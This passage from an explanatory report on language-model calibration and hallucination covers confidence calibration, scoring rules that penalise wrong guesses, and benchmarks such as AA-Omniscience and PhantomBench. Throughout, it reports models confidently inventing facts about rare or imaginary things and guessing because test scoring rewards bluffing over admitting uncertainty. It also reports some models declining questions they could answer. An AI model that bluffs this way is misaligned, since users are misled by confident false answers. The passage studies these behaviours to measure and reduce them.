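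Multicalibration algorithms can also correct a model's confidence without changing the model. The basic version finds the combination of group and confidence level that contributes most to the error, replaces the confidence there with the observed accuracy, and repeats until every group is within the tolerance. In the example, it would lower the confidence on local questions from 80% to 40% and then stop, because the common questions are already within the tolerance. The pooled Brier score would fall from 0.16 to 0.128.

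Measured calibration depends on how the researcher groups the answers. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) examined Qwen3-8B's answers to computer-security questions, using confidence scores they had already corrected by topic. Answers with a confidence of 70–80% had an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But within this range, accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% for the other 53 answers. Confidence was almost the same in both groups.

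Adding groups based on features of the reasoning reduced the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with topic groups alone. The smallest gain was on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure subjects. There, a single correction for all answers had already reduced the score from 0.382 to 0.148, and topic groups reduced it further to 0.114. These corrections need marked answers to similar questions, which would be hard to gather for small places.

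### Hard and easy questions

Local questions tend to be hard for models, so calibration on them depends on how well models adjust their confidence to difficulty. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, using 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They preregistered their analysis plan. Across six question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, a signed gap of +9 points.

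That average combines overconfidence on hard tests with underconfidence on easy ones. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, Llama 3.1 70B stated 90% confidence but got 38% right. On reading questions from the SAT, the college admission test, OpenAI's o3 stated 76% confidence and got 98% right.

These tests differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers designed another, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. They give the model an American's sex and current age, and the model guesses the person's age at death. It then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the true probability from the US government's life tables. For the one-year range, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, while the true figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5%, while the true figure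 was 92.0%.

Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it to confidence changing less than accuracy when difficulty changes. The five models marketed as reasoning models adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better, with an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for the other six.

Some of that advantage may come from memory. Using a model as a judge, the researchers found strong evidence of specific life-table values in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses and in none of Claude Haiku 3's. The hard-easy effect remained when they removed all responses with any such evidence, but this left only 35 to 45 questions each for DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

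Models can be underconfident on hard questions. In *ConfidenceBench*, high-performing models stated 25% confidence, the level set for "I don't know", on questions designed to be unknowable, even though their guesses were right far more often than that. Those questions, like LifeEval's, contain clues to their difficulty. A question about a county clerk gives little indication of how many sources record the name, so it may be harder for a model to lower its confidence, though none of these tests measured that directly.

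### Comparing models that differ in accuracy

Ranking models by calibration scores can be misleading. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that a more accurate model can get a better score without handling confidence any better. Suppose two models state 90% confidence on every answer, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. Only their accuracy differs, but their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.40, and their Brier scores are 0.17 and 0.41.

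Yang and colleagues developed accuracy-controlled evaluation (ACE), which compares two models in three ways:

- Instance alignment uses only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. In their tests, this kept a median of 78% of the questions.
- Distribution alignment keeps all the answers but changes the weights of the more accurate model's. To bring a model from 80% accuracy down to 50%, each right answer counts as 0.625 of an answer and each wrong one as 2.5.
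- Candidate alignment asks both models to rate the same set of answers, which includes one from each model.

They used ACE to compare large open-weight models with small ones, and to compare the same model with extended reasoning on and off, or set high and low. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and gpt-oss families. The model with the lower ordinary ECE remained better calibrated under all three controls in only 28.3% of 120 comparisons. This weakens earlier claims that larger models and reasoning models are better calibrated.

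Some findings still hold after the controls. Rankings changed much less often when the models' accuracies were within 10 percentage points of each other. The models were also generally more confident on questions they both got right than on questions they both got wrong, so their confidence was informative. The objection applies only to comparisons between models, so ECE is still a meaningful summary of one model's calibration on one test.

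However, the controlled scores can penalize a perfectly calibrated model. A model that states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0, but after reweighting to 50% accuracy, its ECE is 0.30. Controlled scores are useful for comparing how two models assign confidence, but users need the ordinary figure to know whether answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The local gap in the 1,000-question example is a real calibration failure, even though lower accuracy causes it, because confidence does not fall with accuracy.

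Accuracy also explains most of the differences in a set of results from 2025. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tested six models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that models found very hard at the time. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 0.450 | 80% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20.4% | 0.612 | 82% |
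| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 0.750 | 83% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 0.810 | 86% |

When a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Adding accuracy to ECE gives an estimate of average confidence, which is rough here because the models left 6% to 33% of the questions unanswered. The estimate was between 80% and 86% for all six models, and all were badly overconfident. Chhikara concluded that larger models were better calibrated overall, but they seem to have been about as confident as the small ones and better calibrated only because they were right more often. When GPT-4o could choose from four options, its accuracy rose to 73.4% and its ECE fell to 0.037, though its average confidence was probably still near 80%.

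Mistakes in a test's official answers, like those in the trivia test, also lower measured accuracy and so raise calibration error. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty items in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. With the corrections, GPT-5.2's measured accuracy rose from 33% to 43%, and its calibration error fell from 45 to 36 points.

### Comparing models with people

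Researchers can also compare a model's calibration with people's. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) did this through trivia matches between 17 human teams and three models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B. Each of the 243 questions gave progressively easier clues, and a team could buzz in with an answer at any point. Answering early showed confidence, and teams lost points for wrong answers. The models buzzed when their token probability passed a threshold the researchers set using records of people playing older questions.

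The stronger models were more accurate than most of the people for much of each question, but the people were generally better at judging when to buzz. To measure this judgment separately from accuracy, Sung and colleagues asked 15 players to guess after every clue and say whether they would buzz. For most of the question, players with the right answer were more than 50% likely to buzz, compared with less than 45% for the models. The models were also typically more likely than the players to buzz with a wrong answer, and GPT-4 was the most likely to do so.

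The comparison was demanding for the models because the players were experienced and the question writers had revised their clues to mislead GPT-3.5. Even so, in every subject category, GPT-4o had a slightly better ratio of right to wrong buzzes than the human players.

Sung and colleagues also developed CalScore, a measure that penalizes a confident error more when few people have yet found the answer, since users are then less likely to notice the mistake. By this measure, models were worst calibrated on questions with several plausible answers. They were best calibrated when a clue contained a name closely tied to the answer, even if the name was obscure, such as the neighborhood of Midwood in a question about Brooklyn.

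## Declining to answer, and scores that penalise wrong guesses

In the trivia matches, teams lost points for wrong answers, so they had to decide how sure they needed to be before buzzing. An assistant makes a similar decision when it either answers a question or declines. The best choice on a test depends on how it scores right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

### When answering pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and deducts *k* points for a wrong answer. If an assistant's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is:

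*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

Answering pays only if this is more than 0, the score for abstaining. Rearranging gives the answering threshold:

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

The table shows the threshold for several penalties. The last column gives the expected score for an assistant that has a 30% chance of being right when it names Joan Petrie as county clerk.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering threshold | Expected score at a 30% chance |
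|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.30 |
| 0.25 | 20% | +0.13 |
| 0.5 | 33% | −0.05 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 |

When wrong answers aren't penalised, guessing always has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know", even if the guess is a random one at a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for each wrong answer on questions with five options. A blind guess had a 20% chance of being right, so it gained nothing on average.

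The rule only helps an assistant that can estimate its chance of being right. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the model stated 80% confidence on its 200 local questions but got only 40% right. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it would answer them all and lose 40 points, whereas abstaining would have scored 0. Its 640 points on the common questions would still bring its total to 600, so a total score can also hide overconfidence on local facts.

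### Why ordinary grading rewards bluffing

Kalai and colleagues use the zero-penalty case to explain why assistants still state false facts confidently. Their argument covers both stages of training.

The first part concerns pretraining. To produce only true statements, a model would in effect have to tell true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a pretrained model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate at telling them apart. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a model can learn. For such facts, they derive a bound, explained in the next section, from the share that appear only once in training.

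A finished assistant need not make these errors. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would make none, and post-training could move a model towards that behaviour. The second part of the argument is that the tests developers use to compare models discourage admitting uncertainty. If two models are identical except that one says "I don't know" when unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will score higher on any test that gives zero to both wrong answers and abstentions.

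Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and following instructions. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies from 1 to 10, and under its guidelines "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented details.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question's instructions and deducting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. At 75% the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2. The paper recommends adding this scoring to established tests, because a few specialized hallucination tests cannot outweigh the many popular ones that reward guessing. Researchers could then compare a model's accuracy and errors at different thresholds to check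 whether it answers only when its chance of being right is high enough, without requiring it to state a percentage.

### Does the argument hold?

The argument about post-training rests on incentives, not an experiment. The mathematics shows what a test-taker should do to maximise its score, but not that developers train their models to maximise these particular scores, or that habits learned on coding tests carry over to questions about birthdays.

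A small experiment by Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, supports part of it. They trained three open models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters in two ways. One gave 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and the other penalized wrong answers according to a stated threshold. They then tested the models on new questions from two standard sets, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, using a scoring rule with penalties.

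On both sets, all three models did better after training with penalties. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B averaged about +0.03 per question with that training and −0.13 without it. The result confirms that a reward without penalties can teach a model to guess too much, though it cannot show how much this affected commercial assistants. Even with penalties, the trained model scored slightly below zero in five of the six comparisons, so it would have scored higher by always abstaining.

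Changing only the instructions had even less effect. When Terven and colleagues told the original Qwen3-14B to answer only if its confidence exceeded 65% or 85%, it answered 79% of the TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those answers wrong. A well-calibrated model that followed the instruction would have had an error rate below 35% at the 65% threshold and below 15% at the 85% threshold. The true error rate was probably lower than 43%, because the automatic grading required an exact match with a listed answer and rejected some correct replies.

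The researchers had more success with a separate component that checked each answer and withheld those it rated too likely to be wrong. They compared it with a simpler filter based on a calibrated version of P(True), the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. On TriviaQA, the component let through answers to 31% of questions, compared with 20% for the filter, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong, compared with 23%. But on NQ-Open, where the researchers had not trained or calibrated it, 43% of the answers it let through were wrong, and it did worse than always abstaining. Penalties for wrong answers can make abstaining the better choice, but a model still needs a reliable way to identify which answers to withhold.

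Web search does not remove the incentive to guess either. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a search finds no clear answer, a test without penalties still rewards a guess.

### SimpleQA and three-way grading

SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions mentioned earlier, made it common to grade abstentions separately. OpenAI researchers introduced it in 2024 in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. A grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

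One of its summary scores, the F-score, combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If a model gets *c* answers right in *m* attempts at *N* questions, its F-score is 2*c* / (*N* + *m*). An extra guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. For a model with an F-score of 40%, that means any guess with a better than 20% chance of being right. The threshold never exceeds 50%, and it is lower for models with lower F-scores.

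In 2025, Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a smaller, revised set of 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates and corrected unreliable official answers. Another successor, AA-Omniscience, tests specialist knowledge rather than general trivia and includes the penalty for wrong answers in its main score.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The topics fall into six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

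An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other recognized sources, using the latest version of each source where possible. Each question had to have one short, exact answer that an expert could know without having seen the source. The system rewrote or removed questions that failed these requirements. For example, it narrowed a question about a contract-law case by adding the court and the year, and dropped one that asked when a web page was last modified.

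The developers also tested the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard, so the error rates are a poor guide to how often the same models are wrong on everyday questions. Jackson and colleagues warn that using GPT-5 to write the questions could favor related models.

The models answer closed-book. The instructions tell them to give only the answer and to be clear if they do not know or need more information, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The instructions do not state the penalty for a wrong answer or a confidence threshold, so the test falls short of what Kalai and colleagues propose, and a model has to infer how cautious to be.

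Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. An answer of "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. For software versions the answer must match exactly, so "1.5" is wrong if the official answer is "1.5.0".

The grading of hedged answers is more generous. One of the grader's examples asks who proposed a philosophical thought experiment. The response includes a disclaimer of knowledge, but gives Alvin Goldman and Carl Ginet as possibilities. The right answer is Ginet, and the response counts as not attempted. A model can therefore name a likely candidate without a penalty, as long as the response also includes a disclaimer.

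The test reports three main figures. In the formulas, *c* is the number of correct answers, *p* the number of partially correct ones, *i* the number of incorrect ones and *a* the number of abstentions:

- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so the answering threshold is 50%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right. It counts all wrong answers, including fabrications, outdated answers and confusions with similar entities. Other tests, including PhantomBench (covered in the next section), use the same name for different quantities.

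Artificial Analysis penalises wrong answers only on factual questions. In its announcement of the test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), it argues that a model should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail can be useful in other tasks, such as writing new software. Kalai and colleagues want penalties for wrong answers in coding tests too.

### The launch results of November 2025

Only three of the 36 models tested at launch had an index above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus was highest, with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. All the others gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. The table shows four of the models. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, leaving out partially correct answers. Selective risk is the share of attempted answers that are wrong.

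| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of all the models at launch, less than a third of GPT-5's. It declined most of the questions it could not answer, but it could answer so few that more than half of the answers it gave were still wrong, about the same share as for GPT-5.

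All the developers faced the same popular tests, but their models' hallucination rates ranged from 26% to 81% in this table alone. The tests' incentive to guess can't fully explain these rates, because developers evidently made different choices about how cautious their models should be. Larger models were generally more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

Scores rose quickly, mainly because models became more accurate. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports an index of 13 for Google's model, which was 14 percentage points more accurate than Grok 4. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured an accuracy of 67.2% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. The newer model also had a higher hallucination rate, at 72.6% compared with 63.6%. As a share of all questions, right and wrong answers each increased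 by about 1.8 percentage points, so the two models had the same index.

### Version 1.1 and its leader

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions and covers the same number of topics as the old one. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected ambiguous or wrong questions, and added new ones. It also changed the grading model and renamed the index the "net score".

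Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leaderboard, also compares results on the published and private questions. The average difference across 86 models was 0.2 points, so there is little sign that models had an advantage on the published questions.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its maximum effort setting, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of its answers were wrong, counted over all questions. The other 9% were abstentions or partially correct answers. Out of 100 questions, it therefore got about 79 right and 12 wrong, which gives two very different error rates:

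- Hallucination rate: 12 / (12 + 9) = 57%
- Selective risk, ignoring partially correct answers: 12 / (79 + 12) = 13%

About 87% of the answers Fable 5.2 attempted on this test were right, even though its hallucination rate is 57%. A reader deciding whether to believe an answer needs the selective risk, which is the share of attempted answers that are wrong. The hallucination rate is more useful to a developer, because it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it can't produce the right one. At 57%, Fable 5.2 still has much to gain from being taught to decline.

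Readers can also use the hallucination rate to estimate selective risk on questions that are much harder for the model than those in the test. Suppose Fable 5.2 could correctly answer only 30% of questions about small counties and still gave wrong answers to 57% of the rest. Out of 100 questions, it would get 30 right and about 40 wrong, so its selective risk would be 57% instead of 13%. This assumes that the hallucination rate stays the same on local questions, which AA-Omniscience does not test.

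The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose that, out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 learned the answer to one it used to decline. Its accuracy would rise to 80% and its selective risk would fall slightly. But its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, because the same 12 wrong answers would be divided by the 20 questions it didn't answer correctly, instead of 21. Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so learning the extra answers would slightly lower the model's overall score.

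A high hallucination rate also does not prove that a model is poorly calibrated. If Fable 5.2 stated 87% confidence in every answer it attempted, its average confidence would match its accuracy on those answers, despite its 57% hallucination rate. AA-Omniscience records whether the model answered, but not how confident it was.

### Models that rarely guess

Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, have hallucination rates of about 4%, meaning they give a wrong answer to about 4% of the questions they fail to get right. Despite this caution, neither has one of the three highest net scores on the leaderboard, which are 67, 65 and 64, all for versions of Claude Fable 5.2.

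Given those scores, neither Gemini model can be much more than about 65% accurate, because a model with a hallucination rate of 4% needs roughly that accuracy to reach a net score of 64. The table compares Fable 5.2 with a model at that limit and with a less accurate one that is equally cautious. The last column includes partially correct answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Selective risk | Declined or partly right |
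|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| 4% hallucination rate, 65% accuracy | 65% | 1.4% | 2% | 34% |
| 4% hallucination rate, 40% accuracy | 40% | 2.4% | 6% | 58% |

Even at 40% accuracy, the cautious model's answers would be wrong less than half as often as Fable 5.2's, but it would leave many more questions unanswered. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With a penalty of 1, Fable 5.2 scores 67 points, and a model with 65% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate scores about 64. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5.2 would score 43 and the other model about 61, if both gave the same answers as before.

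A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining almost every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. If a model with that rate got only 5 out of 100 questions right, it would get about 8 wrong, so most of its answers would be false. The hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy.

### What AA-Omniscience leaves out

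A model that declined every question would have a net score of 0, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 at launch. The most cautious model still attempted 42% of the questions, and the problem matters less at the top of the leaderboard now that the best models score above 60. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0, but answering would raise a model's expected score whenever it had more than a 33% chance of being right, down from 50%.

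The AA-Omniscience instructions also invite models to abstain. Chatbot users rarely tell models they can decline, and the 2024 tests by Yona and colleagues showed that models decline far less often without such a reminder. AA-Omniscience may therefore overstate how cautious assistants are in ordinary conversations.

None of the six domains covers local facts. A few questions have local answers, such as the county where a farm in an Arkansas court case was located. Those questions count towards law or another subject, so the results do not show whether models guess more about small places. All the launch questions were in English, and many of the sources came from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries.

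The test also reveals little about recent facts. Jackson and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the launch questions need information that first became public in 2025. The questions also specify details such as a software version or the year of a court decision so that only one answer is correct. This makes the grading fairer but removes much of the uncertainty about whether a fact has changed. A user who asks for the current clerk of Harlow County gives no such detail, and a model can't tell from the question that Joan Petrie has left the post.

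## Rare and specialist facts

A language model learns through many small updates, so it has little chance to learn a fact that appears only once or twice in its training data. Mathematical results and experiments link this rarity to wrong answers. There is less evidence on whether assistants also become less confident as facts get rarer.

### Facts that appear once in training

Kalai and colleagues derived a lower limit on how often a base model, which has had only pretraining, gets arbitrary facts wrong. An arbitrary fact is one that no pattern predicts, such as a birthday. The limit is roughly the singleton rate, the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The latest version of the proof is in Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

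Suppose the training text contains ten statements about birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give the birthday of a different private person. The singleton rate, which is the share of statements that are the only one about their subject, is therefore 20%. Alan Turing's method uses this rate to estimate the chance that the next statement will be about someone new. About a fifth of questions that follow the same pattern would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The errors come from questions about these unseen people, and the model may well have memorized the two birthdays that appeared once.

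A base model gives birthdays even for people who don't appear in its training data, because it imitates text that states the birthdays of obscure people as well as famous ones. These birthdays are guesses, so nearly all are wrong.

The full result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training examples, and *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the lower bound is 18.0% for 100 million training examples and 7.7% for one million. For 10,000 examples it falls below zero, so the theorem gives no useful bound for a small collection of facts, such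 as the names of one state's county clerks.

The proof also assumes that the training text has no errors, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that users ask about subjects in the same proportions as they appear in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when these assumptions fail. The proof also treats facts as arbitrary, but a model can often guess someone's birthplace from their name, for example, so it may do better on such facts than the theorem suggests.

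In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) ran controlled simulations in which the hallucination rate rose approximately in line with the singleton rate. They then deliberately made the model less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. In some cases this halved the hallucination rate.

The limit does not apply to an assistant that avoids such errors by abstaining. Its δ would be large, which is why Kalai and colleagues describe a model without errors as uncalibrated. But δ compares the model with its training text, not its confidence with its accuracy, so a model that abstained could still be well calibrated in the ordinary sense.

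Rarity isn't the only cause of errors. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real ones are usually mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be less reliable than a database for storing titles.

### Frequency and accuracy

Two studies from 2023 found that models answer more accurately when the relevant facts are common. Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents related to each question. Mallen and colleagues built PopQA and used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. The models in both studies are long out of date.

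*NanoKnow* (2026) found the same pattern in nanochat, a small model whose training text is public, so the researchers could count how many documents contained each answer. Without search, nanochat was more than twice as accurate on answers found in at least 51 documents as on those found in one to five. Accuracy still generally rose with frequency when the researchers supplied a relevant document, so search may not entirely remove the disadvantage of rare facts.

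*LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through pretraining and found that a fact's frequency alone did not explain whether the model learned or forgot it. When the fact first appeared in training and how differently documents name the same person or place may also matter.

Larger models get more rare facts right, but they still do worse on them than on common ones. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews research in which average performance improved with model size but failures on infrequent and specialist knowledge persisted. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) summarizes earlier work the same way.

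*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 53.3% of GPT-5 mini's answers on PopQA were wrong, as were 44.4% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's. Both are cheaper models in their families, so the leading assistants' error rates are probably lower.

When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the questions and got 22% of those wrong, but it declined to answer more than half of the questions it would have got right. Gemini, given the same instruction, answered 70% and got 32.5% of those wrong.

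### Questions about things that do not exist

Testing models on very rare facts is hard because the examiner needs a reliable source for every answer. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) avoids this problem by using questions about terms and entities that do not exist. If a model gives a date for an imaginary festival, it must have invented the date or taken it from something else.

The researchers made up names that resemble real ones. For technical terms, they joined parts of existing words and used the result to replace a word in a real term. For example, they made "entermolecule" from "enteric" and "macromolecule", then changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". For entities such as events, conferences and creative works, they combined a common pattern with a less common phrase, as in "Methods in Intelligent Human".

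This produced 109,573 names. The researchers searched for each name, in several capitalizations, in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and removed the 31,001 that appeared at least once. They then removed some entities to avoid repeating the same patterns too often, leaving 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities, a total of 62,411 names.

A name can be missing from Dolma and still exist, especially if someone coined it after the collection ends in 2023. The researchers also checked 2,260 of the names using Gemini 2.5 Flash with Google Search. It flagged 4.6% as existing, but removing those names changed no result by more than 1.12 percentage points.

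The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of all responses that do not abstain, whereas the AA-Omniscience rate leaves out questions the model answers correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged the responses and counted one as an abstention if it expressed enough uncertainty, questioned the name or asked for more context.

Six small open-weight models answered the full benchmark. On average, they gave a meaning for the imaginary term or entity in 33.4% of cases, but when asked directly whether it existed, they said it did in only 16.2%. Averaging the published results for the same models gives 22.0% for questions asking for a date and 28.7% for questions asking for a place. A question such as "Where did it happen?" implies that the event is real, and models often accepted this. Asked about the imaginary "Delta Air train crash", Gemma 3 placed it in North Tarrytown, New York.

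Rates varied widely between models around these averages. Across all four question types, Gemma 3's rate was 73.3% and Llama 3.1's was 7.3%. Larger models were not always more cautious. On questions about the location of imaginary entities, the rate was 3.7% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 36.2% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

Specialist training did not reliably help either. On imaginary legal terms, a model adapted for law had a rate of 89.7%, compared with 63.8% for the general model it came from. In medicine, one specialist model did much better than its general counterpart and another did worse.

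Google's Gemini models were the only proprietary ones tested. These are their hallucination rates on a sample of 1,200 imaginary entities:

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 31.7% | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 38.0% | 25.7% | 34.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.7% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 27.7% |

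The newer models gave fewer invented dates and places than Gemini 2.5, but Gemini 3.6 Flash gave invented answers more often than 3.5 Flash on all four types of question. The four models supplied a meaning for imaginary technical terms 33% to 42% of the time. The study did not cover Gemini 4, GPT-5 or any Claude model.

In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) asked 57 models, including GPT-5, to rate how much they knew about 200 invented bacterial species, such as "Solispira lumina". The models gave a rating 33.6% of the time instead of recognizing that the species was unknown. GPT-5 correctly rejected 97.5% of the names, while the worst model rejected only 8%. The instructions told the models to reply "NA" if a species was not real, which made this an easier test than PhantomBench's questions about dates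 and places.

PhantomBench counts every substantive answer as an invention, which makes it simple to mark but can mislabel errors. Some models confused an imaginary term with a similar real one and replaced it without saying so, for example by answering about the "death-inducing signaling complex" when asked about "deathinducing excitation". The score can also miss false statements. The researchers read 64 responses that counted as abstentions and found false information in 17.2% of them.

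### Imaginary things as a substitute for rare ones

Jung and Gonen propose using imaginary names to study how models handle rare ones. To test this, they compared imaginary names with real names that appeared at most 15 times in Dolma, and with common ones that appeared at least 500 times. They measured how often eight models abstained on each group, with separate results for terms and entities and for each of the four question types.

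Abstention rates on imaginary names had a correlation of 0.777 with those on rare names and 0.306 with those on common names. The models also abstained in similar ways on imaginary and rare names, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting a different name. General caution alone should have produced a stronger correlation with common names.

This supports using imaginary names to study when models abstain. It does not show that models are wrong as often about rare things as about imaginary ones, because the comparison did not check the accuracy of answers about real things. An answer about an imaginary festival is always wrong, but one about an obscure real festival may be right. The correlation also doesn't show that models abstain equally often on both.

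Many narrow questions are also about little-known details of things the model recognizes. A model can have learned that a county has a clerk without having learned the clerk's name, so its ability to detect unfamiliar names would be little help.

### Specialist questions and missing context

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI models respond to questions that omit their main subject. In May 2026, the researchers gave 142 questions to five open-weight models from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Nvidia, each in a complete version and a version without the subject. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two people marked the responses.

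The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Leaving out the subject raised the share of attempted answers that were wrong from 39.1% to 52.0%. Only 5.7% of the attempted answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption about the missing subject or noted that something was missing. Local questions often lack such details, for instance when a user asks for "the county clerk" without naming the county.

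Across both versions, 57.4% of the models' answers to specialist questions were wrong, compared with 34.0% for general questions. Some of these errors come from 14 faulty questions, which referred to answer options that the models never saw. Without those questions, the error rates are 54.5% and 28.6%.

The remaining gap doesn't isolate the effect of rarity either. Of the 64 specialist questions, 34 came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 28 from a test of clinical knowledge. A model can get a question about a popular myth wrong because the false answer is common, even if the true one is easy to find.

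The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a clear hedge, although some of these had weak qualifiers such as "likely". They hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), but the difference was too small to help a reader much. Hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56. An instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedges.

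Missing context had little effect on how often wrong answers contained a hedge. The rate was 27.3% when the question was incomplete and 22.3% when it was complete, a difference that could be due to chance.

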